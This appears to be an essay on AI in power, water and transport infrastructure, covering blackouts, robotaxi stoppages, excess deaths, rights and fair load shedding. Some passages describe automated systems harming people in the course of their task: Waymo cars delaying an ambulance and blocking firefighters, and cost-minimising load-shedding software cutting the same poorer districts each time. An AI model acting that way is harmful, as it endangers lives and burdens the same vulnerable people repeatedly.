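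Forecasts can also be accurate in a severe storm. In January 2024, PJM's demand peaked at 134,777 MW, almost as high as during Elliott. PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024) reports that the forecast error stayed within 3% and that PJM sent large amounts of power to its neighbours. Data from Elliott may have improved the models, or the later storm may have been easier to predict.

Driverless taxis meet unfamiliar conditions more often than power grids do, because city streets change constantly. Stopping is usually the safest response for a single car, but several stopped cars can block a road. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*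 (2026) describes the same problem across the 15 US cities where the company was deploying cars by August.

### Operators who stop checking

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, is a well-documented case of operators trusting their software too much. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio and the control room of the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software there stalled. The operators got no warning of this, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal.

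Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. All three were operating within their limits, the first at only 44% of its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms. A neighbouring utility had already telephoned at 14:32 to report that a line had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no record of the disconnection and dismissed the report. Over the next hour, the operators relied on outdated information on their screens to discount what other callers told them.

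FirstEnergy's computer staff knew from automatic pages that servers had failed, but they did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the operators whether they were receiving alarms. The staff first heard about the alarm fault at 15:42, just after the third line had gone out of service. The task force concluded that by then only heavy load shedding around Cleveland could have relieved the lines, and operators who believed that the grid was healthy had no reason to order it. The wider blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

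AI played no part in the blackout of 14 August 2003. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) attributes the alarm system's failure to a bug in some four million lines of conventional code. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) argues that the bug was not a true cause, because the fault lay with the people and organisations whose decisions had left the grid exposed. NERC is right that a better-run control room would have noticed the problem. But operators of an AI tool could also fail to notice a problem, and a model that quietly becomes less accurate is harder to detect than an alarm system that has stopped completely.

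In Ohio, the harm occurred because warnings never arrived. The European Commission did not address this kind of failure when it excluded outage-warning tools from the high-risk category.

Good software is still useful to operators. Relying on it heavily can make ordinary days safer, but it can also make a failure of the software much more harmful. Suppose operators catch 90 of every 100 developing faults by themselves, while a new AI tool catches 99. If they keep checking as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, only one fault in 1,000 will escape both. If they stop checking, one in 100 will escape, which is still a tenth as many as before the tool arrived. But if the tool then fails silently, they will miss every fault.

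HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* argues that a recommendation tool gradually becomes "a de facto decision-maker" as operators grow used to it. This is plausible, especially where software makes recommendations easy to accept, as it may soon do for Germany's train dispatchers. But the article offers no measurements, and the Ohio blackout was a single incident in one control room. A better test would put trained operators in a simulator, give half of them an AI adviser that is occasionally wrong, and count the errors each group catches. Repeating the test after a year, with the adviser switched off, would show how much skill the operators had lost.

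Manual skill could matter even more in a waterworks than in a control room with several experienced people on each shift. An operator who joins a plant like Hwaseong after the AI has taken over dosing may never have calculated a dose by hand under pressure. Written instructions will not help much if the operator first has to dose manually during a flood.

### One fault in many places

Common-cause failure means that one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. This happened on a small scale at FirstEnergy in 2003, when the server running the alarm software failed and a backup server took over as planned. The system transferred the alarm program to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A backup running the same program protects against a broken machine but not against a fault in the program.

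AI could create this problem on a larger scale if many utilities bought the same model. Forecasting already depends heavily on a few suppliers. According to S&P Global, Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak electricity demand across nine North American grid operators. Each operator has its own data and settings, so their models are not identical, and the holiday error in Texas seems not to have spread to the others. But a mistake in a shared update could reach several operators in the same week.

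Shared errors would also weaken the safeguards in the reserve example. A neighbouring grid can normally send 500 MW to prevent a power cut. If it uses the same forecaster and has made the same 700 MW mistake, it has only 300 MW of its own reserve left and will probably keep it. During Elliott, the Kentucky utility lost imports because the weather had left its neighbours short of power too, even without any shared software.

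A clearer case of simultaneous failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Gioino (2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and some passengers waited up to two hours. Nobody reported any injuries.

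It is unclear whether AI caused the Wuhan stoppage. Police described it as a "system failure" and were still investigating when the first reports appeared. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) lists it as an AI incident because AI drives the cars, but this classification does not identify the fault. A failure in a network connection or an ordinary server could stop a whole fleet even if every car's driving model worked perfectly. Passengers would be stranded either way, and a regulator that looked only at the driving model might miss the part most likely to stop every car at once.

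#### When every car asks for help

Many companies rely on people to step in when an AI system's confidence is low. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that these requests rose well above normal at about 17:00. The workers fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions until they received an answer. The company suspended its service at about 17:55.

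An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour together. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, the workers can keep up. If the traffic lights go out and each car sends two, 1,600 requests arrive and 400 are still waiting at the end of the hour. A car that sends a request then will wait 20 minutes. The workers perform as well as before, but the company hired only enough of them for cars that need help at different times.

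Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably a count of stops, because it exceeds the number of cars in the area.

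Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS. This defence is reasonable, but Waymo accepts that its waiting cars added to the congestion, so this is a confirmed case of AI contributing to a transport disruption. The company has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Unlike hiring a few more remote workers, both changes address the shared cause.

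### When one service brings down another

Failures can also spread between pieces of equipment, and from power to water or transport. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through the grid too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how rising voltage made generators disconnect. Some of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it further and more generators disconnected. The alternating-current links to France and Morocco were lost 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation.

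Operators in Spain had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on manually. About 58% of it was connected just before the collapse, and there was no time to connect the rest. Many renewable generators ran on fixed settings and did not respond to the changing voltage. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was too much voltage. Cutting off customers would limit the damage in a power shortage like the one in the reserve example, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to push voltage up.

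The panel found no single cause, and the factors it lists do not include AI. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Portugal and Spain lost all their load, and restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The case partly supports more automation, since fast automatic voltage control could have acted when people could not. But control software this fast can also do damage within seconds, so operators would need to test its limits beforehand.

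In Richmond, Virginia, a power failure caused the water supply to fail. On 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut the power to the city's treatment plant, and the switch that should have connected a second supply did not work. Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), an independent study by an engineering firm, reports that the battery units that should have closed the valves also failed, so water kept flowing downhill through the filters into an underground tank. The tank overflowed and flooded the rooms that held the pumps and electrical equipment.

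The power was off for only about 80 minutes, but normal water production did not return until 9 January. WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’: VDH report on Richmond’s 2025 water crisis released* (2025) reports that about 230,000 city residents had to boil their water. The Virginia Department of Health lists three neighbouring counties that were wholly or partly under the same boil-water advisory, which did not end in all of these areas until 11 January.

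The Richmond study lists 24 contributing factors, and AI is not among them. The engineers concluded that the city's failure to test the battery units caused the crisis. Staff had known for decades that the tank could overflow and had learned to work around the problem. Once the area had flooded, closing the valves by hand was not feasible. Similar failures could occur at any waterworks that relies on an automatic valve, or on staff taking over, to contain an error by its AI dosing controller. A valve that looks independent on a diagram may depend on a battery that nobody has checked.

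The effects of the San Francisco power cut spread further, from traffic lights to driverless cars and then to the emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Crews or company staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stanford CIS notes that some cars were blocking others, so crews might have to move them in a particular order.

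The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could freeze after an earthquake or flood if they lost contact with their remote staff. According to Waymo's filing, the delays in December came from a backlog of requests, not lost connections. The warning still holds because remote oversight needs a phone network, which needs electricity. A utility that supervises an unstaffed plant from a distant control room has the same dependency.

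### Has AI caused or prevented a major failure?

None of the power and water failures described here is a confirmed case of AI in a control system causing a major loss of service. The alarm software that failed in Ohio was conventional, and investigators put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. Investigators in Spain found a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control, and those in Richmond blamed the city's failure to test a backup. Forecasting models made large errors during Winter Storm Elliott, but power station failures were the main problem. In San Francisco, AI made an existing transport disruption worse, and in Wuhan the cause was still unknown when the first reports appeared.

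This should be only moderately reassuring. Closed-loop AI is still new in most waterworks and control rooms, so it has been through few rare emergencies. Its errors are also easy to overlook. If a bad forecast leaves a grid short of reserve and a power station then fails, the official report may well list the power station as the cause. To identify the forecast's role, an investigator would have to examine the forecast, how much reserve operators held because of it, and what they would have done otherwise.

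The evidence that AI has prevented failures is also indirect. Learned controllers have reduced voltage violations in simulated grids, and K-water's software alerts staff to worn bearings before a pump breaks down. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings show that its cars can handle most dark traffic signals without help. In Texas, a better model might have reduced forecast errors during Elliott if the operator had been ready to use it. These are good reasons to expect AI to prevent some failures, but none is an identified case of AI preventing a power cut or water shortage.

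A prevented failure leaves little trace. When staff replace a bearing after a warning, nobody finds out whether the pump would have broken down the next day or lasted another five years. Richmond's engineers recommended more automation, including valves that close when the power fails, but this requires reliable batteries and ordinary control equipment rather than a machine-learning model.

A utility could test its warning software at little cost. It could install the software on all its pumps and, among those whose failure would not interrupt supply, show operators the alerts for a random half. After a year or two, it could compare breakdowns in the two groups to measure how many failures the AI prevents, and count the faults the software missed to measure how many operators would miss if they relied on it.

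## What such failures do to people and their rights

AI did not cause past blackouts and water failures, but they give a fair idea of what an AI failure of the same size would do. A person on a home ventilator is in the same danger whether a bad AI forecast, a storm or a worn cable cut the power.

### Deaths in three blackouts

Researchers usually measure the toll in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from other years. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell modelled daily deaths in New York City from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends, to estimate how much deaths rose on the blackout days of 14 and 15 August 2003. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and other deaths by 25% (12% to 41%), or about 90 extra deaths in all. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, whereas they would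 have dipped soon after the blackout if it had only killed people who were about to die anyway.

In February 2021, the Texas grid operator cut power to millions of people during Winter Storm Uri, many of them for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that officials classed 148 as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible, and that nearly two-thirds of the deaths were due to hypothermia. BuzzFeed News (2021) fitted a model to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 and subtracted deaths from COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths in one week, with a range of 426 to 978. The economist Karlinsky gives a preliminary figure of 814 in *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*.

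The counts differ because the official one includes a death only if a medical examiner or coroner connected it with the freeze. Texas DSHS's *Disaster-Related Mortality Surveillance* asks certifiers to report disaster deaths within 24 hours if they can, but by then a heart attack in a freezing flat may look like any other. BuzzFeed News found a spike in deaths from cardiovascular disease that week, which suggests that certifiers missed many such cases. The statistical estimates include these deaths, but also those of people who died from the cold in homes that still had power. In HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), Karlinsky responds that neighbouring states also had bad weather but kept their power and saw no similar rise in deaths. This is good evidence that the outage caused most of the additional deaths, although the neighbouring states did not have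 exactly the same cold or the same houses.

The official list and the excess-death estimate both miss people. HPPR reported that Manjula Shah, aged 85, died of hypothermia in Austin and is on the official list. Her husband Lalji died four months later, and their daughter believes that losing his wife hastened his death. He is not on the list, and he died too late to be included in the estimate, which covers one week in February. BuzzFeed News also found no clear excess in deaths after Hurricane Harvey killed roughly 100 people in Texas in 2017, so excess-death estimates can miss that many deaths in a state that large. News reports are even less complete. *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (2023) used them to find 136 deaths across nine states, far fewer than Texas alone had counted.

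The blackout of 28 April 2025 left most of Spain and Portugal without power for around ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated how many people would have died without it, using the most accurate of three models trained on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024. Over that day and the next two, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. The authorities had confirmed seven deaths from the blackout. Portugal had six more deaths than predicted, with a range of −65 to 73, so the study detected no effect there.

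Over a full week, Spain's estimated excess fell to 72 deaths (−202 to 319), which is compatible with no excess. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days. A longer period also includes more ordinary days, whose random variation can hide a small effect. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's official monitoring system in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* and estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days (−35 to 330). That excess ranked twelfth among the 162 spring days they examined, so chance could explain it. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the seven confirmed, but the data can't show whether it killed 30 or 300.

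| Blackout | Conditions | Estimated excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | Hot, a day or more | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Freezing, several days for many | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 |
| Spain, 2025 | Mild, about ten hours | 167 (28 to 300) | 3 |

In the reserve example, 250,000 homes lost power, affecting about 600,000 people. At these rates, about two of them would die in conditions like Spain's, seven in conditions like New York's and 14 in conditions like Texas's. An outage of only an hour or two would probably kill fewer. The Texas rate is an average that includes residents who kept their power, so the rate among those who lost power must have been higher. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage had little effect on mortality in the Tokyo area. Weather and duration seem to matter about as much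 as the number of homes.

### Contaminated water

In 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium* contaminated Milwaukee's drinking water. *Cryptosporidiosis*, a medical review, reports an estimated 403,000 people affected, 4,400 admitted to hospital and more than 100 dead. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) estimates the cost at $96.2 million, two-thirds of it lost productivity, based on data from 11 hospitals and from investigations during the outbreak. A mild case cost $116 on average and a severe one $7,808.

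Naumova, Egorov and colleagues (2003), in *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection*, compared the water's turbidity with older people's hospital visits for stomach illness. Visits rose five to six days after turbidity did, which matches the time the parasite takes to cause symptoms. A second wave peaked at 13 days and made up about 40% of the excess cases among older people.

If the private utility's AI let turbidity rise and the operator missed the alarm, customers could drink the water for most of a week before hospitals noticed anything. If half of the 200,000 customers fell ill, at Milwaukee's rates about 1,100 would be admitted to hospital and about 25 would die.

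Milwaukee's outbreak was extreme. *The history of cryptosporidiosis* counts at least 895 waterborne outbreaks between 1984 and 2022, with more than 600,000 estimated cases, and Milwaukee may account for around two-thirds of those cases. The *Cryptosporidiosis* review lists 444 American outbreaks from 2009 to 2017, which together caused 7,465 cases and one death. Judging the danger from those 444 outbreaks alone would badly underestimate the worst case.

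### Who is most at risk

The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment. The share is nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods, and neighbourhoods with more such households tend to be poorer. If the 250,000 homes without power were typical of the city, about 19,000 would include someone who uses this equipment. If they were all in the neighbourhoods with the highest shares, more than 40,000 would, even though the grid would have shed the same amount of power.

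McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026), in *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, studied more than 23 million Americans aged 65 and over. They compared days when at least 1% of a county's electricity customers had no power for eight hours with the same weekdays in the same county and month. Many medical batteries last about eight hours. Emergency admissions involving heart and circulatory disease were 2.0% higher the day after an outage, and those involving lung disease were 2.5% higher on the day itself. When at least 5% of customers lost power, the increases were 3.1% and 6.7%. Longer outages did more harm, but the researchers found no duration below which an outage was harmless.

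These percentages look small because they cover everyone in the county, including people who kept their power, but they may overstate the effect of the outages. If only 1% of customers were cut off, a 2% rise would mean that those customers' admissions had tripled. Either many of the outages cut off far more than 1% of customers, or the storms that caused them also sent people to hospital in ways the controls for wind, rain and temperature did not capture.

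McBrien and colleagues expected a stronger effect in counties where more people use medical equipment at home, but for lung disease they found the opposite. Users may have backup batteries, or some may have died before reaching hospital. The count also includes people who use wheelchairs and beds as well as those on ventilators. The result is a reason not to treat everyone on a list of equipment users as equally endangered, but it does not show that people on ventilators are safe without power.

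All the Spanish estimates show differences by age, but the studies disagree about which older people were worst affected. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that 98 of the 167 deaths were among women aged 85 and over, while García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84.

Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes. Normally, about 0.4% to 0.5% of residents died each week. The change in weekly mortality after the storm was 0.13 percentage points worse (0.03 to 0.23) in homes that lost power, water or both than in other homes, and 0.60 points worse (0.04 to 1.16) in homes that lost both. Losing only one had no statistically significant effect. Mortality was falling everywhere as COVID-19 vaccines arrived, and it fell more slowly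 in the affected homes, which a slower vaccine rollout there could also explain. Still, the result makes sense, because staff can work by torchlight or carry water by hand, but they will struggle to do everything when the lights, lifts and taps all fail.

Poor housing adds to the danger because a badly insulated home gets cold or hot faster, and people then improvise. Four of the eight deaths officially reported in Spain and Portugal resulted from fires or carbon monoxide poisoning caused by substitute sources of heat, light or power. None of these studies measured insulation, so the size of its effect is unknown.

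### The rights at stake

Human rights law protects the interests that these failures damage, although a harm is not automatically a violation. The right to life is clearly at stake when a ventilator stops or a home freezes. The right to health covers both treatment and the conditions people need to stay well, such as safe water, so it was at stake for the thousands of people in Milwaukee who went to hospital and recovered.

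The right to water requires a supply that is both safe and sufficient. A utility that closes the outlet valve after a bad chemical dose can protect people from unsafe water but leave them without enough. A blackout can undermine the right to adequate housing even though it evicts no one, because the UN committee that interprets this right includes energy for heating, cooking and lighting in its definition of an adequate home. A flat without heat in a Texas freeze therefore lacks a basic part of adequate housing.

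Freedom of movement is the right most weakly linked to these failures. It mainly stops governments from confining people or barring them from travelling, so it seldom applies to a cancelled train. The argument for applying it is stronger when a wheelchair user is stuck on the tenth floor because the lift has no power. Equality is at stake when the same groups repeatedly lose service, even if nobody intended it.

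An interruption such as a blackout affects everyone on the line at once, without singling anyone out, and many of them never learn the cause, let alone whether a model contributed. When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, by contrast, that person usually receives a letter, knows the decision was about them, and can ask an official to reverse it. A successful appeal can restore the benefit, but no appeal after a blackout can undo the hours a patient spent without oxygen.

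The victims may be impossible to identify even afterwards. If the estimate of 167 deaths in Spain is right, about 160 families have no way to show that the blackout killed their relative. The Shah family in Texas considered suing, but their daughter told HPPR that it seemed almost futile to fight over "something that nobody else wants to take responsibility for".

Large failures attract public attention, which helps the people they harm. A panel of experts will investigate a blackout that affects 50 million people, while a person whom software wrongly refuses a benefit may have to contest the decision alone. Contaminated water is harder to notice at first because people fall ill separately, days later, and may blame something they ate.

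### Whether outages fall unequally

Evidence from the United States fairly consistently shows that disadvantaged communities lose power more often or for longer. *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025) cites a study of New York City in which outages linked to rain or snow lasted an average of 12.4 hours in the most socially vulnerable neighbourhoods and 7.7 hours in the least vulnerable. It also cites an analysis of the 2021 Texas storm that found longer outages in areas with lower incomes and more Hispanic residents. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* also found unequal effects across neighbourhoods in and around Houston, using data on residents' movements, visits to businesses and helpline calls.

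The reasons are less certain. According to *A data-driven approach to quantify disparities in power outages*, utilities usually restore hospitals and emergency services first, then repair fallen lines and then turn to households. This order is sensible, but it can favour homes that share a line with a hospital. *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages* (Ganz, Duan and Ji, 2023) tested whether vulnerable communities waited longer for power after eight hurricanes, allowing for how hard each storm had hit them. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* reports that they found a disproportionate impact, though their county-level data could not show differences between neighbourhoods.

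That paper's own analysis used satellite images of night-time light from 30 hurricanes and found disparities before repairs had begun. If this is right, changing the order of repairs would not be enough to remove the disparities, because some areas lose power more easily. However, satellites measure outdoor light, not the supply to homes. In New York, *Electricity inaccessibility across historically redlined and present-day disadvantaged areas* found fewer interruptions in areas graded best on historical maps of lending risk, so some of the difference may go back generations.

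Other studies found no clear difference by income or wealth. McBrien and colleagues saw no larger effect on people eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. *Recurrent power outages and the mental health burden of grid reliability* found that outages increased mental health admissions by 1.6% in Maryland's large metropolitan areas, but that the effect did not vary reliably with poverty. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear relationship between excess deaths and a region's wealth.

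These findings are compatible with the American evidence on exposure, because they concern how badly people fare once an outage reaches their area, while the studies from New York and Texas concern who loses power and for how long. A rich and a poor pensioner might be equally likely to end up in hospital after eight hours without electricity, even though the poor one has such outages more often. The null results are also weak evidence of equality, because a Spanish region or an American county contains both rich and poor people.

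### Load shedding as a choice

In load shedding, unlike in a storm outage, a person or program chooses whose power to cut. *Fairly Wired* (2025) observes that the only objective of load shedding is to balance supply and demand, usually without regard to fairness. Software can meet that objective and still cut power to the same people every time.

Suppose a grid is short of 100 megawatts for two hours on 12 evenings one winter. Each of its four districts uses 100 megawatts, so cutting off any one of them covers the shortfall. The operator estimates the cost of lost electricity at $10,000 per megawatt-hour in district A, $6,000 in B, $5,100 in C and $5,000 in D.

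| Rule | Evenings cut off (A, B, C, D) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost | 0, 0, 0, 12 | $12.00 million |
| Share between C and D | 0, 0, 6, 6 | $12.12 million |
| Rotate through all four | 3, 3, 3, 3 | $15.66 million |

If either district C or district D must lose power on each of 12 evenings, and cutting off D costs 2% less, an optimiser set to minimise cost would cut off D every time. Splitting the cuts evenly would raise the total cost by only 1%. The cost estimates may also be biased. If they are based on lost business or on what households would pay to avoid an outage, poor districts will look cheaper to cut off because their residents have less money. This can happen even if the program has no data on income or race.

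Telling the optimiser to minimise unserved energy takes prices out of the calculation, but the program can still cut off the same area repeatedly. If a power line is overloaded, cutting off 10 megawatts at its far end may help as much as cutting 15 elsewhere. The program will choose the far end, and will do so again next time because the line has not changed.

Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, studied this with planned shutoffs in California, where utilities turn off power lines in dangerous weather so that they cannot start wildfires. In simplified form, a program without a fairness rule minimises:

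**α × share of demand cut off + (1 − α) × share of wildfire risk remaining**

The operator sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to keeping the power on. The formula doesn't account for who loses power, so cutting off 1,000 homes ten times counts the same as cutting off 10,000 homes once.

Switching off different combinations of power lines can reduce wildfire risk by about the same amount but cut off different communities, so the operator can choose a fairer combination. Kody and colleagues first work out which lines to switch off without considering fairness, then repeat the calculation with a fairness rule, letting wildfire risk rise by only a small percentage. One such rule limits the largest total power loss at any location. The program tracks each location's losses over time, so an area that lost power last week is less likely to lose it today. In simulations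 of the 2021 wildfire season, using real demand data and risk forecasts on a test grid, fairness improved significantly with little effect on the system as a whole.

A badly designed fairness rule can do harm. A rule that requires only equal supply, for example, would allow cutting off every household. Kody and colleagues warn that some methods could cause unnecessary power cuts. *Fairly Wired* avoids this with a principle called leximin, which makes the supply of the worst-served household as large as possible, then that of the next worst, and so on. Under leximin, taking power from one household improves the result only if it helps another that is worse off.

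Estimates of how much efficiency is lost by sharing power cuts fairly vary widely. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) adapted the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to the grid and found that spreading the cuts might slightly increase their total. But in *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), giving each zone an equal number of turns cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the cheapest schedule's 360,210. The loss depends on how much districts differ and how strictly the operator requires equality, as the four-district example shows. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) lets operators set a minimum level of fairness and see how efficiency changes as they raise it, which is more useful than a single estimate.

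Fairness may also speed up repairs. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) simulated 30 days of restoration and found that a method that balanced the work between areas restored power faster than a simple method that grouped faults by distance. The paper did not compare the balanced method with the fastest possible plan.

Sharing power cuts equally among neighbourhoods is not always fair. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) distinguishes horizontal fairness, which gives places similar service, from vertical fairness, which gives more weight to places where an outage does more harm. A two-hour outage can do more harm in a neighbourhood where one household in six uses medical equipment. The utility could cut that neighbourhood off less often, although giving those households batteries might protect them better and would also help in a storm. *Beyond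 Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers shutoffs together with long-term spending on burying power lines, and the choice of lines affects which communities will face shutoffs for decades.

An operator with minutes to prevent a collapse has no time to debate any of this, so cutting the least power possible is a good rule in that case. But a utility can plan its rotation months ahead and record who has already been cut off. McBrien and colleagues found that hospital admissions rose roughly in line with the hours without power. If that pattern holds, rotating short cuts among many homes may not reduce the total number of people who go to hospital, and the case for it rests mainly on equality. People whose batteries last eight hours are an important exception, since four two-hour cuts may be safe for them when one ten-hour cut is not.

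### When a failure is catastrophic

Warnings about infrastructure AI often use the word "catastrophic", but no agreed number of deaths defines it. A sensible use would require the harm to be grave, widespread and irreversible. Richmond's water crisis in 2025 affected more than 230,000 people, but most of the harm was inconvenience that ended within a week. The death of one ventilator patient is grave and irreversible but not widespread, so it would not be catastrophic in this sense.

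Texas in 2021, with hundreds of deaths, and Milwaukee in 1993, with more than 100, clearly qualify as catastrophes. Spain in 2025 is harder to classify. The blackout affected tens of millions of people, but power returned within a day, and the estimated deaths range from a few dozen to 300. The mortality data alone don't establish whether it was a catastrophe, though it might be reasonable to call it one for the economy or public order.

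## State duties and legal remedies after a failure

When a patient on a ventilator dies in a power cut, the state has violated the patient's right to life only if it failed in a duty to protect the patient. The family may also seek compensation from a company, under different rules. If an AI error contributed to the power cut, the family could therefore succeed against only one of them.

### When an accident becomes a violation

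Human rights treaties bind states, so nobody can take a private water company to the European Court of Human Rights. The court instead examines what the government did about a danger, including one that a company created.

Under General Comment 36 (United Nations, 2019), the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life, a government can deprive someone of life by doing nothing if the harm was "foreseeable and preventable". States need laws or other measures against all foreseeable threats to life, whether from the state or private actors, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018). The committee also names water and electricity among the essentials a state may have to secure.

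Under General Comment 15 (2002), from the UN committee on economic and social rights, states that leave the water supply to private companies must regulate them, with independent monitoring and penalties, so that people still get enough safe water. The comment distinguishes states that lack the means to act from those that are unwilling to. Neither comment is binding by itself, but each interprets a binding treaty. The United States has ratified the treaty behind the first comment but not the one behind General Comment 15.

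In Europe, the detailed rules come from court judgments. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a fatal methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must have laws and supervision that deter threats to life in any activity, public or private. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and require those in charge to take practical steps to protect people.

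In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights extended this to a natural hazard, the mudslides that devastated the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. According to Housing Rights Watch's *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, the judges unanimously found that Russia had failed to protect the residents' lives and had held no adequate judicial inquiry. They found no violation of property rights, so the duty to protect life can be stricter than the duty to protect property.

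### The release of water in Vladivostok

Of the three cases, the European Court of Human Rights' *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) is the closest to an infrastructure failure, because it concerns a waterworks during a storm much heavier than forecast.

The Pionerskoye reservoir supplies drinking water to Vladivostok. In June 1999, the head of the state-owned company that ran it warned the city that rubbish and trees were blocking the river channel below. He wrote that if heavy rain forced him to release water, the river might flood an area with more than 5,000 residents. In September, the city's emergency commission ordered officials to clear the channel, tell residents about the danger and restore the flood alarm. Workers removed 30 old cars that autumn, but in July 2001 inspectors again found trees, waste and car bodies in the river.

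On 6 August 2001, forecasters predicted up to 49 millimetres of rain over 12 hours the next day. The company calculated that 1.65 million cubic metres would flow into the reservoir, which had room for 1.7 million. It began releasing 12 cubic metres a second. But at least 236 millimetres fell in 12 hours, most of it between 10:00 and noon. The company had to raise the release to 167 cubic metres a second, but the channel the commission had asked for would have carried only 30 to 40.

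Homes below the reservoir flooded within 15 to 20 minutes. No alarm sounded because the reservoir had no working warning system. Relatives helped a disabled 63-year-old woman escape to her roof, and another woman waded through chest-deep water with her 21-month-old son.

The court accepted that the company had to release the water, since the dam might otherwise have broken, but not that exceptional rain excused the government. Officials had known for two years that they might need to release water urgently, and they had a duty to "assess all the potential risks inherent in the operation of the reservoir". They had left the channel blocked and the alarm broken, and no authority was clearly responsible for the river.

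Six residents brought the case. The three who had been at home won under the right to life because their lives had been in danger, although none of them was injured. The three who had been out did not win on that ground, but all six won their claims over the damage to their homes and property.

Russia also violated the right to life by investigating the flood badly. Prosecutors first pursued the head of the water company, who had sent the 1999 warning, and dropped the case when experts found that his staff had acted correctly. Prosecutors identified the blocked channel as the main cause of the flood. They then opened a second case about the allocation of building plots, but never established who should have cleared the river. An inquiry into an AI failure could go wrong in the same way if it examined only the operator on duty.

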